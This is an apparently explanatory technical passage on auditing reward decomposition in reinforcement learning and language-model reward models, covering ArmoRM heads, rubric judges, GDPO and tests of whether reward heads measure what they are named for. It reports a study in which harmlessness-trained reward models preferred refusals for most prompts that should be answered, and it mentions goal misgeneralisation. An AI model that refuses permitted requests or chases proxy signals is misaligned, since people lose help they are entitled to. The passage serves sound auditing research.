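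With continuous actions, an auditor shouldn't expect the actor's choice to match the critic's best action exactly. The auditor can instead search for the action with the highest composite value and measure how far the value of the chosen action falls below it. If the chosen thrust scores 14.8 and the best scores 15, the critic's values fit the choice well. If the best scores 22, either the actor did not learn what the critic predicts or the critic overestimates an action that was rare in its training data. Simulating the higher-scoring action would show which explanation is correct.

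### Would the agent have acted otherwise?

Value estimates can be accurate and match every choice without showing whether an objective made a difference. The previous section tested this by deleting a component from the sum, but retraining the agent without the objective can give a different answer. In an example with invented numbers, a car values saving time and avoiding collisions, and has to choose between a main road and a narrow lane.

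| Value | Main road | Lane | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | −10 | −12 | |
| Collision | −1 | −2 | |
| Composite | −11 | −14 | Main road |
| Collision deleted | −10 | −12 | Main road |
| Retrained without collision | −9 | −6 | Lane |

Deleting the collision component doesn't change the choice, because the time values are still estimates for a car that will creep along the lane to avoid hitting anything. A car trained without the collision objective would speed down the lane and arrive sooner. Deletion tests whether this one decision would have changed with the car's later driving held fixed, so finding out what a car without the objective would do requires retraining.

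An exact potential-based shaping term is an extreme case, because deleting it can't change any choice, yet an agent trained without it might never have found the landing pad.

Two agents trained on the same reward can behave differently by chance, so an auditor who tests an objective by retraining without it needs several agents trained with the objective and several without. Removing an objective also changes what the agent experiences while it learns. In MacGlashan and colleagues' walking robot, the penalty for falling had more influence than forward progress early in training, but forward progress had more influence as the robot improved. A robot trained without the penalty would probably explore more and walk differently, but that would not show that the penalty governs the finished robot's steps.

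An auditor can also intervene on the trained network. In an agent that adds up its component values, setting one head's output to zero for every action is the same as deleting that component. An actor has no such head, so the auditor has to alter its inputs or internal signals. According to *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), researchers commonly remove whatever an explanation identifies as critical and check whether the agent's performance drops sharply. They may also remove everything else and check that performance stays about the same.

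An intervention can refute a plausible explanation. Lu and colleagues describe an earlier study in which heat maps of the attention of an agent playing Breakout suggested that it was aiming at a tunnel through the bricks. When the researchers mirrored the bricks near the tunnel, the highlighting disappeared, contrary to what that explanation predicts.

Blanking out part of the input is riskier than rearranging it, because the network may behave oddly on an image unlike any in its training data. Moving an obstacle to another lane is therefore a fairer test of a driving agent's response than covering it with a grey square.

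### When tests of faithfulness disagree

Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what produced the decision, and there is no single way to measure it. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that standard measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. One measure is sufficiency, the drop in the model's score when only the features named by the explanation are kept, so lower is better. Another is comprehensiveness, the drop when those features are removed, so higher is better.

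Suppose a driving network sees brake lights, an obstacle and a high speed reading, and brakes with these invented probabilities:

| What the network can see | Probability of braking |
|---|---|
| All three | 0.9 |
| Brake lights only | 0.6 |
| Speed only | 0.3 |
| Everything except brake lights | 0.9 |
| Everything except speed | 0.6 |

One explanation cites the brake lights and the other cites speed. Keeping only the brake lights causes a drop of 0.3 and keeping only speed causes a drop of 0.6, so the brake lights explanation does better on sufficiency. Removing the brake lights causes no drop, because the obstacle is still there, while removing speed causes a drop of 0.3, so the speed explanation does better on comprehensiveness.

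This conflict doesn't arise when the composite value is a simple sum of its components. Let G be the gap in composite value between two actions, and let S_R be the part of G that comes from the components in an explanation. Keeping only those components reduces the gap by G − S_R, and removing them reduces it by S_R. The explanation with the larger S_R does better on both measures, because the gap shrinks less when its components are kept and more when they are removed.

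Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the measure must fit the explanation's claim and intended use. An auditor should remove the speed reading to test the claim that the agent would not have braked without it, and keep only the brake lights to test the claim that they were enough. *RewardExplainer* (2026) checks explanations of reward models in both directions, by adding a feature to a response and by removing it. Shanklin and colleagues' analysis covers tests on a fixed model, so it excludes retraining, which changes the model.

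### Which features the network uses

The label on a component value tells an auditor which reward it forecasts, but not which features the forecast depends on. Suppose every treasure in training stood beside a green flag. The treasure head could learn to respond to the flag, and its values would still pass every accuracy test in which flags and treasures appeared together. The policy might also have learned to head for flags, a failure known as goal misgeneralisation. An auditor could check for both errors by placing a flag without a treasure and a treasure without a flag, then observing the treasure value and the agent's route.

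Lu and colleagues found this kind of problem in Gopher, a game in which a farmer earns rewards for hitting a gopher and for filling its holes. They mapped which parts of the screen affected the component value for filling holes, and the map highlighted the scoreboard, which can't be the cause of the reward because the score changes as a result of it.

Causal state distillation learns a mask for each component reward. The mask keeps some parts of the network's representation of the state and suppresses the rest. Training encourages each mask to suppress things known to be irrelevant, such as the scoreboard, and to keep just enough information to predict that component's reward or value. It also discourages overlap between masks.

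There are two versions, R-Mask and Q-Mask. R-Mask predicts component rewards from the masked states, but the agent still chooses its actions from the full state. These masks therefore show what predicts a reward, which may differ from what the agent uses. Q-Mask calculates the component values from the masked states, so the agent can choose actions using only what the masks leave visible.

To test R-Mask, Lu and colleagues measured how often the agent would choose the same action from the masked states as from the full state. It did so 84.6% of the time in Gopher and 65.8% in Ms. Pac-Man. When they stopped encouraging small and distinct masks, the Ms. Pac-Man figure rose to 88.2%, but the masks then kept most of the state and looked alike. A mask that hides nothing would score 100%, as they point out, so the agreement rate is informative only alongside a measure of how much the masks hide.

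In the treasure and monster grid, the correct masks are known because each reward depends only on the positions of the agent and one object. Q-Mask learned to keep the right coordinates. R-Mask left the monster's coordinates in the treasure mask, even though it predicted the total reward well. In the two video games, R-Mask's masks looked clearer, and Q-Mask's agent did much worse at Ms. Pac-Man, with a return of 19.8 against 27.9. Neither version was reliable in every environment, and the researchers acknowledge that they judged some of the game results by eye.

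Both versions need extra training to be used in an audit. R-Mask is easier to add without restricting the agent, but there is better reason to think Q-Mask explains the agent's decisions. Lu and colleagues expect difficulty when rewards depend on each other, as in Ms. Pac-Man, where eating an energy pill makes the ghosts edible.

### Benchmarks for explanations

Saulières's survey counts 238 papers that deal directly with explainable reinforcement learning, and only 55 of them compare their explanations with those of another method. The survey describes a benchmark that measures fidelity, stability and computing time, but the benchmark covers methods that rate the importance of input features, not methods that use component values.

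In *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*, Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026) propose a benchmark, EvalXRL, that could include reward decomposition. A language-model coding agent receives a deliberately broken reinforcement-learning agent and an explanation method, and tries to repair the agent. The score is how well the repaired agent performs. So far they have published the design and their hypotheses, but no results.

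Some of the planned faults would be a good test of component values. In one game, a large treasure is worth 10 points and a small one 1 point. One fault cuts the large reward to 1.5, and another lowers the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.3. Both make the agent value a distant large treasure less, so a developer could easily repair the wrong thing. When the agent is right beside the treasure, however, the discount hardly matters, so the component value for stepping onto it should be about 1.5 with the first fault and 10 with the second.

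The coding agent can also read the source code and run its own experiments, so Rachum and colleagues include a control with no explanation method. Beating that control would show that component values help with repairs, but some of the values could still be inaccurate, since a developer can fix an agent using a partly wrong explanation.

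## Reading the heads of a language-model reward model

A conventional reward model gives each response a single score. Developers train it on pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a label for the one people preferred. The most popular method uses the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that people prefer response A to response B is

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[R(A) − R(B)]))

where R is the score. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the labels. The score has the same drawback as a composite value, since a response could earn a high one for being helpful or just for being long. A multi-head reward model scores each named quality separately and then combines the scores.

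### How ArmoRM works

In *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) built a model of this kind called ArmoRM. They started with a conventional reward model based on Llama 3 8B, which converts a prompt and response into a long list of numbers called features. They froze this backbone, added 19 heads, each computing its own weighted sum of the features, and fitted the heads to ratings from eight datasets.

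| Dataset | Heads |
|---|---|
| HelpSteer | Helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity |
| UltraFeedback | Overall score, instruction following, truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness |
| CodeUltraFeedback | Complexity, style, explanation, instruction following, readability |
| BeaverTails | Safety |
| Prometheus | Prometheus score |
| Argilla-Capybara | Overall quality |
| Argilla-OpenOrca | Score from a judging model |

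The eighth dataset, on mathematics, shares UltraFeedback's instruction-following head. All ratings run from 0 to 1 after rescaling.

Two of the heads are called helpfulness. One is trained on HelpSteer, which human annotators rated, and the other on UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 rated. The raters followed different instructions, so Wang and colleagues kept the heads separate. An auditor should add the contributions of similar heads before ranking the reasons for a score. If the two helpfulness heads contribute 0.04 each and safety contributes 0.06, safety is the largest single entry, but helpfulness contributes more in total.

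Most of the heads gave higher scores to wordier responses. To correct for this, Wang and colleagues subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from each head:

r_i′ = r_i − λ_i r_verbose

They chose each λ_i so that, on UltraFeedback data, ranking responses by the corrected score had no correlation with ranking them by verbosity.

A small gating network then reads the features of the prompt alone and produces the gating weights g_i, which are never negative and add up to 1. The final score is

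R(x,y) = Σ_i g_i(x) r_i′(x,y)

where x is the prompt and y the response. This lets safety count for more when a prompt invites a dangerous answer and for less when it asks for help with algebra. Wang and colleagues trained the gating network on ten sets of human or model preferences, keeping the backbone and heads fixed.

ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, a test of how often a reward model scores the better of two responses higher. The conventional reward model that supplied its backbone scored 83.6, and a reward model with 340 billion parameters scored 89.3. ArmoRM improved on its backbone most in reasoning and difficult chat questions, and did slightly worse in ordinary chat. The comparison doesn't isolate the heads' contribution, because the gating network also learned from preference data.

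### Comparing two responses

Suppose a reward model has three heads and gives two responses these invented scores, already corrected for verbosity.

| Quality | Response A | Response B | Weighted difference, weights 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | Weighted difference, weights 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.80 | 0.60 | +0.10 | +0.06 |
| Correctness | 0.70 | 0.75 | −0.015 | −0.015 |
| Safety | 0.60 | 0.95 | −0.07 | −0.14 |
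| Total | | | +0.015 | −0.095 |

A wins under the first set of weights because its advantage in helpfulness outweighs B's advantages in correctness and safety, but B wins by a wide margin under the second. If correctness keeps its weight of 0.3, the preference switches to B once safety's weight rises from 0.2 to about 0.23. An audit therefore has to record the gating weights for each prompt as well as the scores.

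The columns work like an RDX, with scores in place of component values. They add up exactly because the gating weights depend only on the prompt and are therefore the same for A and B. If the weights also depended on the response, part of the difference would come from the change in weights and could not be attributed to any single head.

The verbosity correction can change the explanation completely. Substituting it into the formula for the score gives

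R = Σ_i g_i r_i − (Σ_i g_i λ_i) r_verbose

Suppose λ is 0.5 for helpfulness and 0 for the other two heads, and the verbosity scores are 0.2 for A and 0.8 for B. The original helpfulness scores must then have been 0.90 for A and 1.00 for B. Under the first set of weights, the comparison becomes:

| Component | With the correction inside each head | With verbosity listed separately |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | +0.10 | −0.05 |
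| Correctness | −0.015 | −0.015 |
| Safety | −0.07 | −0.07 |
| Verbosity penalty | | +0.15 |
| Total | +0.015 | +0.015 |

Response A is worse on all three named qualities and wins only because it is less wordy. An auditor who read only the corrected heads would report that A won on helpfulness. The correction is also tuned to UltraFeedback, so it may be too strong or too weak for other kinds of responses.

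*Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) uses ArmoRM as a test model, but its main experiments use the model's helpfulness head instead of the combined score. An auditor needs to find out which output a system uses.

They also explain why comparing scores across prompts is risky. Adding a constant to every score for one prompt leaves the ranking of its responses unchanged, and Bradley–Terry training doesn't determine that constant. A response that scores 0.7 on one prompt may therefore not be better than a response that scores 0.6 on another. But the differences between prompts carry some information. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski subtracted each prompt's average score and then selected the top 30% of responses from many prompts, the selected responses were less helpful for all six reward models in their main test. For ArmoRM, average helpfulness fell by 0.13 points on a scale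 from 0 to 4.

### Fixed weights and unused heads

Gating weights don't show why the network produced them. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) criticise gating networks for this in *Multi-head Reward Aggregation Guided by Entropy* and propose fixed weights instead. Their method, ENCORE, starts with ten safety rules, such as avoiding discrimination. A large language model rated about 70,000 pairs of responses on every rule. Li and colleagues then measured the entropy of each rule's ratings, which is zero if all the ratings are the same and highest if every possible rating is equally common.

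Rules with higher entropy agreed less often with human preferences, with a correlation of −0.93 across the ten rules. ENCORE therefore gives them less weight:

w_k = exp(−H_k/τ) / Σ_j exp(−H_j/τ)

H_k is the entropy of rule k, and τ, normally 2, controls how strongly entropy affects the weights. A rule with an entropy of 1 gets about 1.65 times the weight of a rule with an entropy of 2.

On RewardBench's safety tasks, ENCORE scored 88.5, compared with 86.0 for a gating network and 85.5 for equal weights. Nearly all of its lead over the gating network came from one of the five tasks, where ENCORE scored 91.9 and the gating network scored 77.2. On the other four, the two methods scored within 1.2 points of each other.

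Fixed weights are easier to audit, but ENCORE's weights don't show how much its designers care about each rule. A rule that almost every response satisfies has low entropy and gets a high weight, even though it rarely helps to distinguish two responses. A high-entropy rule can also be reliable. A rule that gives 1 to every preferred response and 0 to every rejected one is always right, yet it has the highest entropy a yes-or-no rule can have. Li and colleagues prove that high-entropy rules receive little weight in Bradley–Terry training, but their proof assumes that these rules don't favour the preferred response. The link between entropy and accuracy is a pattern in their data and may not hold for other rules.

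Some reward models have named heads that don't enter the score. In *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) train a head for overall preference alongside heads for qualities such as correctness and verbosity, all on one backbone. Users can take the score from the preference head, from the average of the quality heads, or from both. If they use only the preference head, the score can't be broken down into a sum of the quality heads' outputs, even though those heads influenced the backbone during training. Zhang and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a high preference score guarantees a minimum average across the quality heads, but a single quality could still be very low.

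*Pragma-VL* (2026) describes a reward model for text and images that is closer to ArmoRM. It produces separate scores for interpretation and a weighted score for training. *Curriculum Guided Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Multi Hop Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) uses seven heads for a model that searches for information in several steps. The weights change during the search, with the penalty for each step growing from 0.02 to 0.10, so an auditor needs the weights for the step being audited.

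Other recent reward models have no quality heads to read. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) trains one type that produces a single score and another that writes a critique before giving a score.

### Rubrics as named components

Many newer systems ask a language model to grade responses against a rubric, which is a list of explicit criteria. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes analytic rubrics, which have grades for several dimensions, from atomic ones, which consist of yes-or-no questions. Unlike ArmoRM's heads, the criteria can be different for every prompt.

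Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, generated rubrics with five to ten criteria from about 100,000 scientific and technical documents. The model in training sees only a question, while the judge also sees the source passage. The judge returns a score for each criterion and a brief justification. If z_j is the score on criterion j, from 0 to 1, and α_j is its share of the total weight, two responses differ in reward by

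R(A) − R(B) = Σ_j α_j [z_j(A) − z_j(B)]

The training algorithm receives only the total, so an auditor can reconstruct the reasons for it only if the developers save the judge's full output. They should also save any errors, because this system gives a response a reward of 0 when the software can't read the judge's reply, which makes a formatting failure look like a terrible answer.

The total score can be more reliable than the scores for individual criteria. Suppose the total is the average of ten criteria, and the judge's errors on them are independent, each with a standard deviation of 0.2. The error in the total then has a standard deviation of 0.2/√10, or about 0.06. An auditor who wants to explain a result by a single criterion should therefore run the judge several times, although repetition won't remove a consistent bias.

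Some rubrics include penalties, and developers often limit the final reward to between 0 and 1. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives a standard formula for this. Suppose the positive criteria are worth 10 points, and a response earns 2 of them but incurs two penalties of 4. Its total is −6 out of 10, which becomes a reward of 0. Removing one penalty raises the total to −2, but the reward is still 0. The weighted criteria no longer add up to the reward, so the auditor needs the total from both before and after the limit is applied.

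The same paper distinguishes explicit aggregation, in which the judge scores each criterion, from implicit aggregation, in which the judge reads the whole rubric and gives one score. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) uses implicit aggregation because it requires fewer calls to the judge. Implicit aggregation leaves an auditor no component scores to inspect. The auditor could ask the judge to score the criteria later, but those scores would be new judgments and might not match the original score.

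### What the reward model preferred and what the language model wrote

A reward model's heads show only why it scored one finished response higher than another. The language model does not use the heads when it generates text, and its choices also depend on what it learned before reinforcement learning.

Bhattarai and colleagues' training objective shows how much the starting point can matter. It maximises the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

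E[R(x,y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π is the policy, π_ref is the starting model, and KL measures how far apart they are. The policy that maximises this objective satisfies

π(A|x) / π(B|x) = [π_ref(A|x) / π_ref(B|x)] × exp([R(A) − R(B)] / β)

In the earlier case, A beats B by 0.015. With Bhattarai and colleagues' β of 0.01, that difference multiplies the ratio of A's probability to B's by about 4.5. If the starting model was 20 times as likely to write B as A, the trained model is still about 4.5 times as likely to write B. The reward model scores A higher, but that doesn't explain why a user will usually see B. Real training may also stop well short of this ideal policy.

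In best-of-n sampling, the reward model makes the choice, because the language model writes n responses and the system returns the one that the reward model scores highest. The heads therefore explain why the system returned that response instead of the other candidates, but not why the language model wrote any of them.

### Keeping rewards separate in GDPO

An auditor needs records from training to find out how the objectives shaped the language model. GRPO makes this difficult because it adds up the rewards for each response before comparing the responses in a group. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows that this discards useful information, using an example with two responses and two rewards that can each be 0 or 1.

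| Total rewards | GRPO advantages | GDPO advantages |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.71 and +0.71 | −0.71 and +0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.71 and +0.71 | −1.41 and +1.41 |

GRPO treats a response that earns both rewards the same as one that earns only one of them. GDPO instead applies GRPO's calculation to each reward separately, then adds the advantages and rescales the sums across the whole training batch. In a test of software tool use, a small model trained with GDPO averaged 32.8% accuracy, compared with 30.2% for GRPO, and used the correct format more often.

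Separate advantages can reveal a conflict between rewards that is not visible in the final update. Suppose three responses earn (1, 1, 0) on the first reward and (0, 0, 1) on the second. Every total is 1, so GRPO gives all three an advantage of 0. GDPO gives advantages of about (0.58, 0.58, −1.15) for the first reward and the exact opposite for the second. With equal weights, these add up to 0, as in GRPO, so Liu and colleagues' statement that GDPO gives non-zero advantages here is true only for each reward separately. An auditor could see from the log that the two rewards disagreed, even though neither affected the update.

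Dividing by the standard deviation changes how much each reward counts, as it did when the legged robot's training normalised each critic's advantage. The log should therefore include each group's standard deviations.

The stated weights may not reflect what a model learns. Liu and colleagues trained a model to solve mathematics problems in no more than 4,000 tokens, with one reward for correctness and another for length. Cutting the length reward's weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how often the model exceeded the limit. The length reward was much easier to earn, so the model learned to satisfy it even at the lower weights.

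With GDPO, giving the length reward only to correct answers raised accuracy on a hard set of competition problems from 53.1% to 57.7%, but it also raised the share of responses over the limit from 0.2% to 12.3%. The new reward depends on correctness as well as length. A short wrong answer now scores 0 for "length", so an auditor could mistake it for a long answer.

Other methods adjust the weights automatically during training, so the log has to record them at every update. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) adjusts the weights based on how close the model is to mastering each reward, and *SAW* (2026) adjusts them based on the stage of training.

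### Dividing credit among subtasks

GDPO keeps the objectives apart but, as *MemCalib* (2026) notes, still gives every token in a response the same advantage. *Reinforcement Learning with Decomposed Subtasks* (Terzolo, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) also tries to assign credit to particular parts of a long task. In its example, an agent carrying out simulated science experiments fails to gather the right items in one attempt, and in another gathers them but misinterprets the results. Both attempts score 0.4, so GRPO treats them identically.

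In Terzolo and colleagues' method, the language model grades its own attempt from 1 to 5 on each of several fixed subtasks. It also names the turn that decided how each subtask went. The method then divides the attempt's actual reward R among the subtasks:

r_k = R (g_k − 1) / Σ_j (g_j − 1)

where g_k is the grade for subtask k. If every grade is 1, the subtasks get equal shares. Subtracting the group's average share gives an advantage for each subtask, and the method concentrates this advantage on the tokens around the deciding turn.

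Suppose the first attempt gets grades of 2 for gathering and 4 for reasoning, and the second gets 4 and 2. The shares are 0.1 and 0.3 for the first attempt and 0.3 and 0.1 for the second. In the second attempt, gathering has an advantage of +0.1 and reasoning has an advantage of −0.1. Training therefore encourages the steps that gathered the items and discourages the steps that misread the results.

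The shares always add up to the real reward, so the model can't raise its total by grading itself generously. But this also makes the shares hard to interpret. If the first attempt's gathering grade rose from 2 to 4 while its reward stayed at 0.4, the reasoning share would fall from 0.3 to 0.2, even though the reasoning was just as good. If an attempt earns 0, every share is 0 whatever the grades. An auditor should read the grades alongside the advantages and remember that both depend on the model's judgment of its own work.

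The method improved the best score by 11.5 points on the science task and by 9.8 points on a grid-navigation game, compared with GRPO. On two information-finding tasks, the gains were small enough to be noise. The method also lets the model retry failed attempts, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of dividing the reward.

Terzolo and colleagues log several measurements that would be useful in an audit, including how often the subtask advantages within an attempt have different signs and how closely the combined advantages correlate with those of GRPO. A correlation close to 1 means that dividing the reward has barely changed which attempts training favours. When the software can't read the grades for a group, the method falls back on ordinary GRPO, so the log should mark those groups.

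An auditor also needs a record of the subtask names. For the long research task, the paper's list of subtasks includes "source_selection" and "synthesis", but its charts use different names, such as "analytical_reasoning" and "citation_practice". An auditor would have to find out which list the training run used.

### A critic with one head per preference

Some training methods do learn component values for a language model. *Beyond Compromise* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a critic with a separate head for each preference, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. Each token is an action and gets a separate advantage for each preference, as with Munn and colleagues' robots. An auditor could use these numbers to find where in a response expected harmlessness fell.

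The method doesn't simply add up the weighted advantages. If a token is bad for one preference but good for the others overall, a mask m between 0 and 1 reduces the penalty. For two preferences, with a sensitivity setting of 1, the mask is

m = 2 / (1 + exp(A_other))

where A_other is the positive advantage for the other preference. Suppose a token has advantages of +1 for helpfulness and −1.5 for harmlessness, each with a weight of 0.5. The plain sum is −0.25, which would make the token less likely. The mask is about 0.54, so the harmlessness penalty shrinks from −0.75 to about −0.40 and the total becomes about +0.10. Training now makes the token more likely. An auditor who had the stated weights but not the masks would get the direction of the update wrong.

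A critic with several heads doesn't always have one for each objective. In *VETTA* (2026), one head estimates the value of each turn and the other the value of each token. In *CDE* (2025), disagreement among the heads encourages the model to explore. *From Outcomes to Steps* (2026) uses one head to estimate future reward and another to estimate the chance of completing the task, but the two estimates don't add up to a total value.

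Even a complete log of advantages doesn't show exactly how each objective changed the model. PPO and GRPO limit how far one round of updates can change the policy. With Bhattarai and colleagues' limit of 20%, a positive advantage stops having an effect once a token is 1.2 times as likely as when the model wrote it. Each of their training steps also combines 2,048 responses, so the effect of any single advantage is hard to isolate.

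## Checking that a reward head measures what its name says

A reward head is named after the ratings it was trained on, but it may have learned to respond to something else that correlates with those ratings. Label validity is the extent to which a head measures the quality it is named for. This differs from faithfulness. ArmoRM's heads affect its score because the score is their weighted sum, but an "honesty" head that responded to a confident tone instead would affect it just as much.

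In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) trained some small reward models only on preferences about harmlessness. In one test set, these models scored the refusal higher for 98.7% of the prompts that a model should refuse, but scored the answer higher for only 5.8% of the prompts that a model should answer. The models had learned something closer to a refusal score than a harmlessness score.

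An auditor can look for such problems by reading the developers' documentation, then measuring the correlations between heads, testing the heads on responses that differ in only one quality, and finally changing the network itself.

### The name in the documentation

ArmoRM's heads produce a list of 19 numbers. An auditor who matches them to names in the wrong order will test the wrong heads, so the names and their order should come from the developers, not from someone else's summary. Wang and colleagues give the full names in an appendix. For example, the safety head is "beavertails-is-safe", and the verbosity head used in the length correction is "helpsteer-verbosity".

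The full names also identify the training data, which limits what a head can be expected to measure. Each example had ratings only from its own dataset, and training ignored the missing ones. The five code heads therefore learned only from about 50,000 coding examples. ArmoRM will still give a poem a score for code readability, but its training included no code readability ratings for poems. The safety head learned from labels that were either 0 or 1, so a score of 0.5 is closer to an estimate that half of such responses would be labelled safe than to a judgment that the response is moderately safe.

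The documentation also shows which heads' scores should largely agree. Wang and colleagues describe HelpSteer's correctness rating as quite similar to UltraFeedback's truthfulness rating, so an auditor testing how ArmoRM responds to factual errors should expect the scores from both heads to change.

### Why correlated heads are not proof of failure

If the helpfulness and correctness heads almost always rise and fall together, they may be measuring the same thing. But two accurate heads can also be strongly correlated, because answers that are good in one way tend to be good in others.

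Even if one head perfectly identifies helpful responses and another perfectly identifies correct ones, the correlation between them depends on the responses they score. If 40 out of 100 responses are both helpful and correct, 40 are neither, 10 are only helpful and 10 are only correct, the correlation is 0.6. If there are 25 responses of each kind, it is 0.

For heads like ArmoRM's, which compute weighted sums of the same features, the correlation is

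corr(r_i, r_j) = w_iᵀΣw_j / √(w_iᵀΣw_i · w_jᵀΣw_j)

Here w_i and w_j are the two heads' weights, and Σ describes how the features vary together across the tested responses. The weights are fixed after training, but Σ changes with the responses, so the correlation does too.

*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) shows that a correlation may reveal little about errors. Zhu constructed short science answers with known correct verdicts on every item of a ten-item checklist, then had the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 judge them. In the 180 answers with usable verdicts, the model was wrong on 4.7% of items, nearly always because it accepted a statement that the answer didn't contain. Yet the average correlation between items was 0.098 for both the model's verdicts and the correct ones. In simulations with the same error rate, a coefficient closely related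 to this correlation ranged from 0.01 to 0.68, depending only on how much the answers varied in quality.

Zhu recommends calculating the same statistic from error-free labels for the same responses. Suppose two heads correlate at 0.85. If trusted ratings of the two qualities correlate at 0.8, the heads' correlation is no reason to doubt them, but if the trusted ratings correlate at 0.3, at least one head may not be measuring the quality it is named for.

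Human ratings are an imperfect standard for this comparison because random error lowers the correlation between ratings of different qualities. If two qualities truly correlate at 0.8 and half the variation in each rating is independent random error, the ratings correlate at 0.4. Heads that had learned the true qualities would still correlate at 0.8, so they would look twice as entangled as the ratings.

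A rater who likes a response may score it too highly on every quality, which is called the halo effect. Zhang and colleagues allow for something similar in the theory behind their reward model, where they assume that quality scores rise with overall preference and that errors in the quality labels are positively correlated with errors in the preference labels. A head trained on such labels can learn the raters' general impression along with the quality it is named for.

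People's ratings can also reflect features they weren't asked about. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 29,347 responses rated by 1,396 people. Among responses to the same prompt, length, formatting and refusal language were at least as strongly associated with the overall ratings as text measures of qualities people had been asked about, such as factuality and safety. A reward model trained on ratings like these could easily learn to score length or refusal under the name of a different quality.

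### Halo in judges that score by rubric

The same question applies to language models that grade responses against a rubric, because one impression may determine several of their scores. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) had four models judge answers to 500 difficult user queries. Each judge scored correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style separately, then gave an overall verdict. The rank correlation was above 0.93 for most pairs of criteria, and Feuer and colleagues conclude that the judges could not meaningfully distinguish the criteria. They may be right, but without correct ratings for the same answers, we can't tell how much of the correlation arises because answers that are better on one criterion really are better on the others.

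An earlier paper, *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024), analyzed 12,000 judgments by GPT-4o to find a few underlying scores that could account for the correlations among the same five criteria. Correctness, completeness and style all depended mainly on one underlying score, while conciseness depended on another. Safety was nearly independent of everything else.

A head can be uncorrelated with the others and still not measure what its name says, since a head that produced random numbers would also be uncorrelated with them. In Feuer and colleagues' experiment, GPT-3.5 often failed to give a safety score. Conciseness was distinct from the other criteria, but partly because the judges ignored it in their overall verdicts.

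They also measured how well the five scores explained each judge's verdict. The scores left about 26% of the variation in verdicts unexplained for GPT-4o-mini and about 90% for one version of DeepSeek-R1-32B. This problem can arise when a rubric judge gives its overall verdict separately from its scores, but not in ArmoRM, which calculates its verdict from the head scores.

Researchers have not settled whether language models show more halo than people. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) reports an audit of 12 language models that scored student essays in Portuguese and English. Sunkavalli registered the hypotheses and methods before collecting any data. The audit measured halo as the correlation left among a judge's scores after a statistical model had accounted for essay quality, judge severity and criterion difficulty, so that an essay's real all-round quality would not count as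 halo.

In the planned comparison, the models' average halo was 0.264, against 0.148 for trained human raters. This narrowly exceeded the required difference of 0.10. But the models had scored Portuguese essays on one rubric and the people had scored English essays on another. When Sunkavalli had the models score the same English essays on the same criteria as the people, the result reversed:

| English essay set | Median model | First human rater | Second human rater |
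|---|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.59 |

No model showed more halo than the more halo-prone human rater on either set. Sunkavalli treats this second comparison as the better estimate but still calls the question open. The comparison was not in the registered plan, and the halo measure is unstable. The same human raters scored between 0.00 and 0.26 when the statistical model included only people, and between 0.36 and 0.59 when it also included the language models.

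Scoring each criterion in a separate call seems to reduce halo. In Sunkavalli's test on six cheaper models, median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, although one model did not improve. Feuer and colleagues found that separate scoring changed the scores considerably but preserved the ranking of the models being judged. The change in scores still matters to an auditor who needs to know why one response won.

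Agreement with another language model is weak evidence that a score is valid. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared several automated judges on seven datasets with graded human ratings, and in all seven the judges agreed with one another more than with the human ratings. On one set of assistant replies, the average agreement was 0.66 between judges and 0.31 between judges and people, where 1 is perfect. ArmoRM's UltraFeedback ratings came from GPT-4, so if another language model agrees with a head based on those ratings, both may be making the same mistake.

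### Pairs that differ in one quality

A more direct test uses pairs of responses that are identical except for one quality. If someone changes a correct date to a wrong one, the correctness head should give the altered response a lower score. The test also needs edits that don't change the quality being tested, such as rewording a sentence, because otherwise a head that reacts to every change would appear very sensitive to that quality.

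In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how seven language-model judges responded to relevant and irrelevant edits. The judges had to decide whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. Human annotators, rather than another model, determined which edits changed the correct verdict. The judges kept the same verdict after 94.5% of the irrelevant edits but changed it after only 31.9% of the relevant ones. A test with only irrelevant edits would have scored these judges highly, but it would also have given a perfect score to a judge that always gave the same answer.

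The researchers made the comparison fair to all the judges by asking for graded scores and choosing the cut-off for each verdict themselves. Reward heads already give graded scores, so an auditor can choose a cut-off too. Suppose 95% of irrelevant edits change a head's score by less than 0.04. The auditor can then count how many relevant edits change it by more than 0.04 in the right direction.

To find out whether the matching head responds most, the auditor has to run every head on every kind of edit. Some heads' scores vary more than others', so it helps to divide each change by the standard deviation of that head's scores on ordinary responses. The numbers in the table are invented and show the average fall in the score.

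| Edit | Correctness head | Helpfulness head | Safety head |
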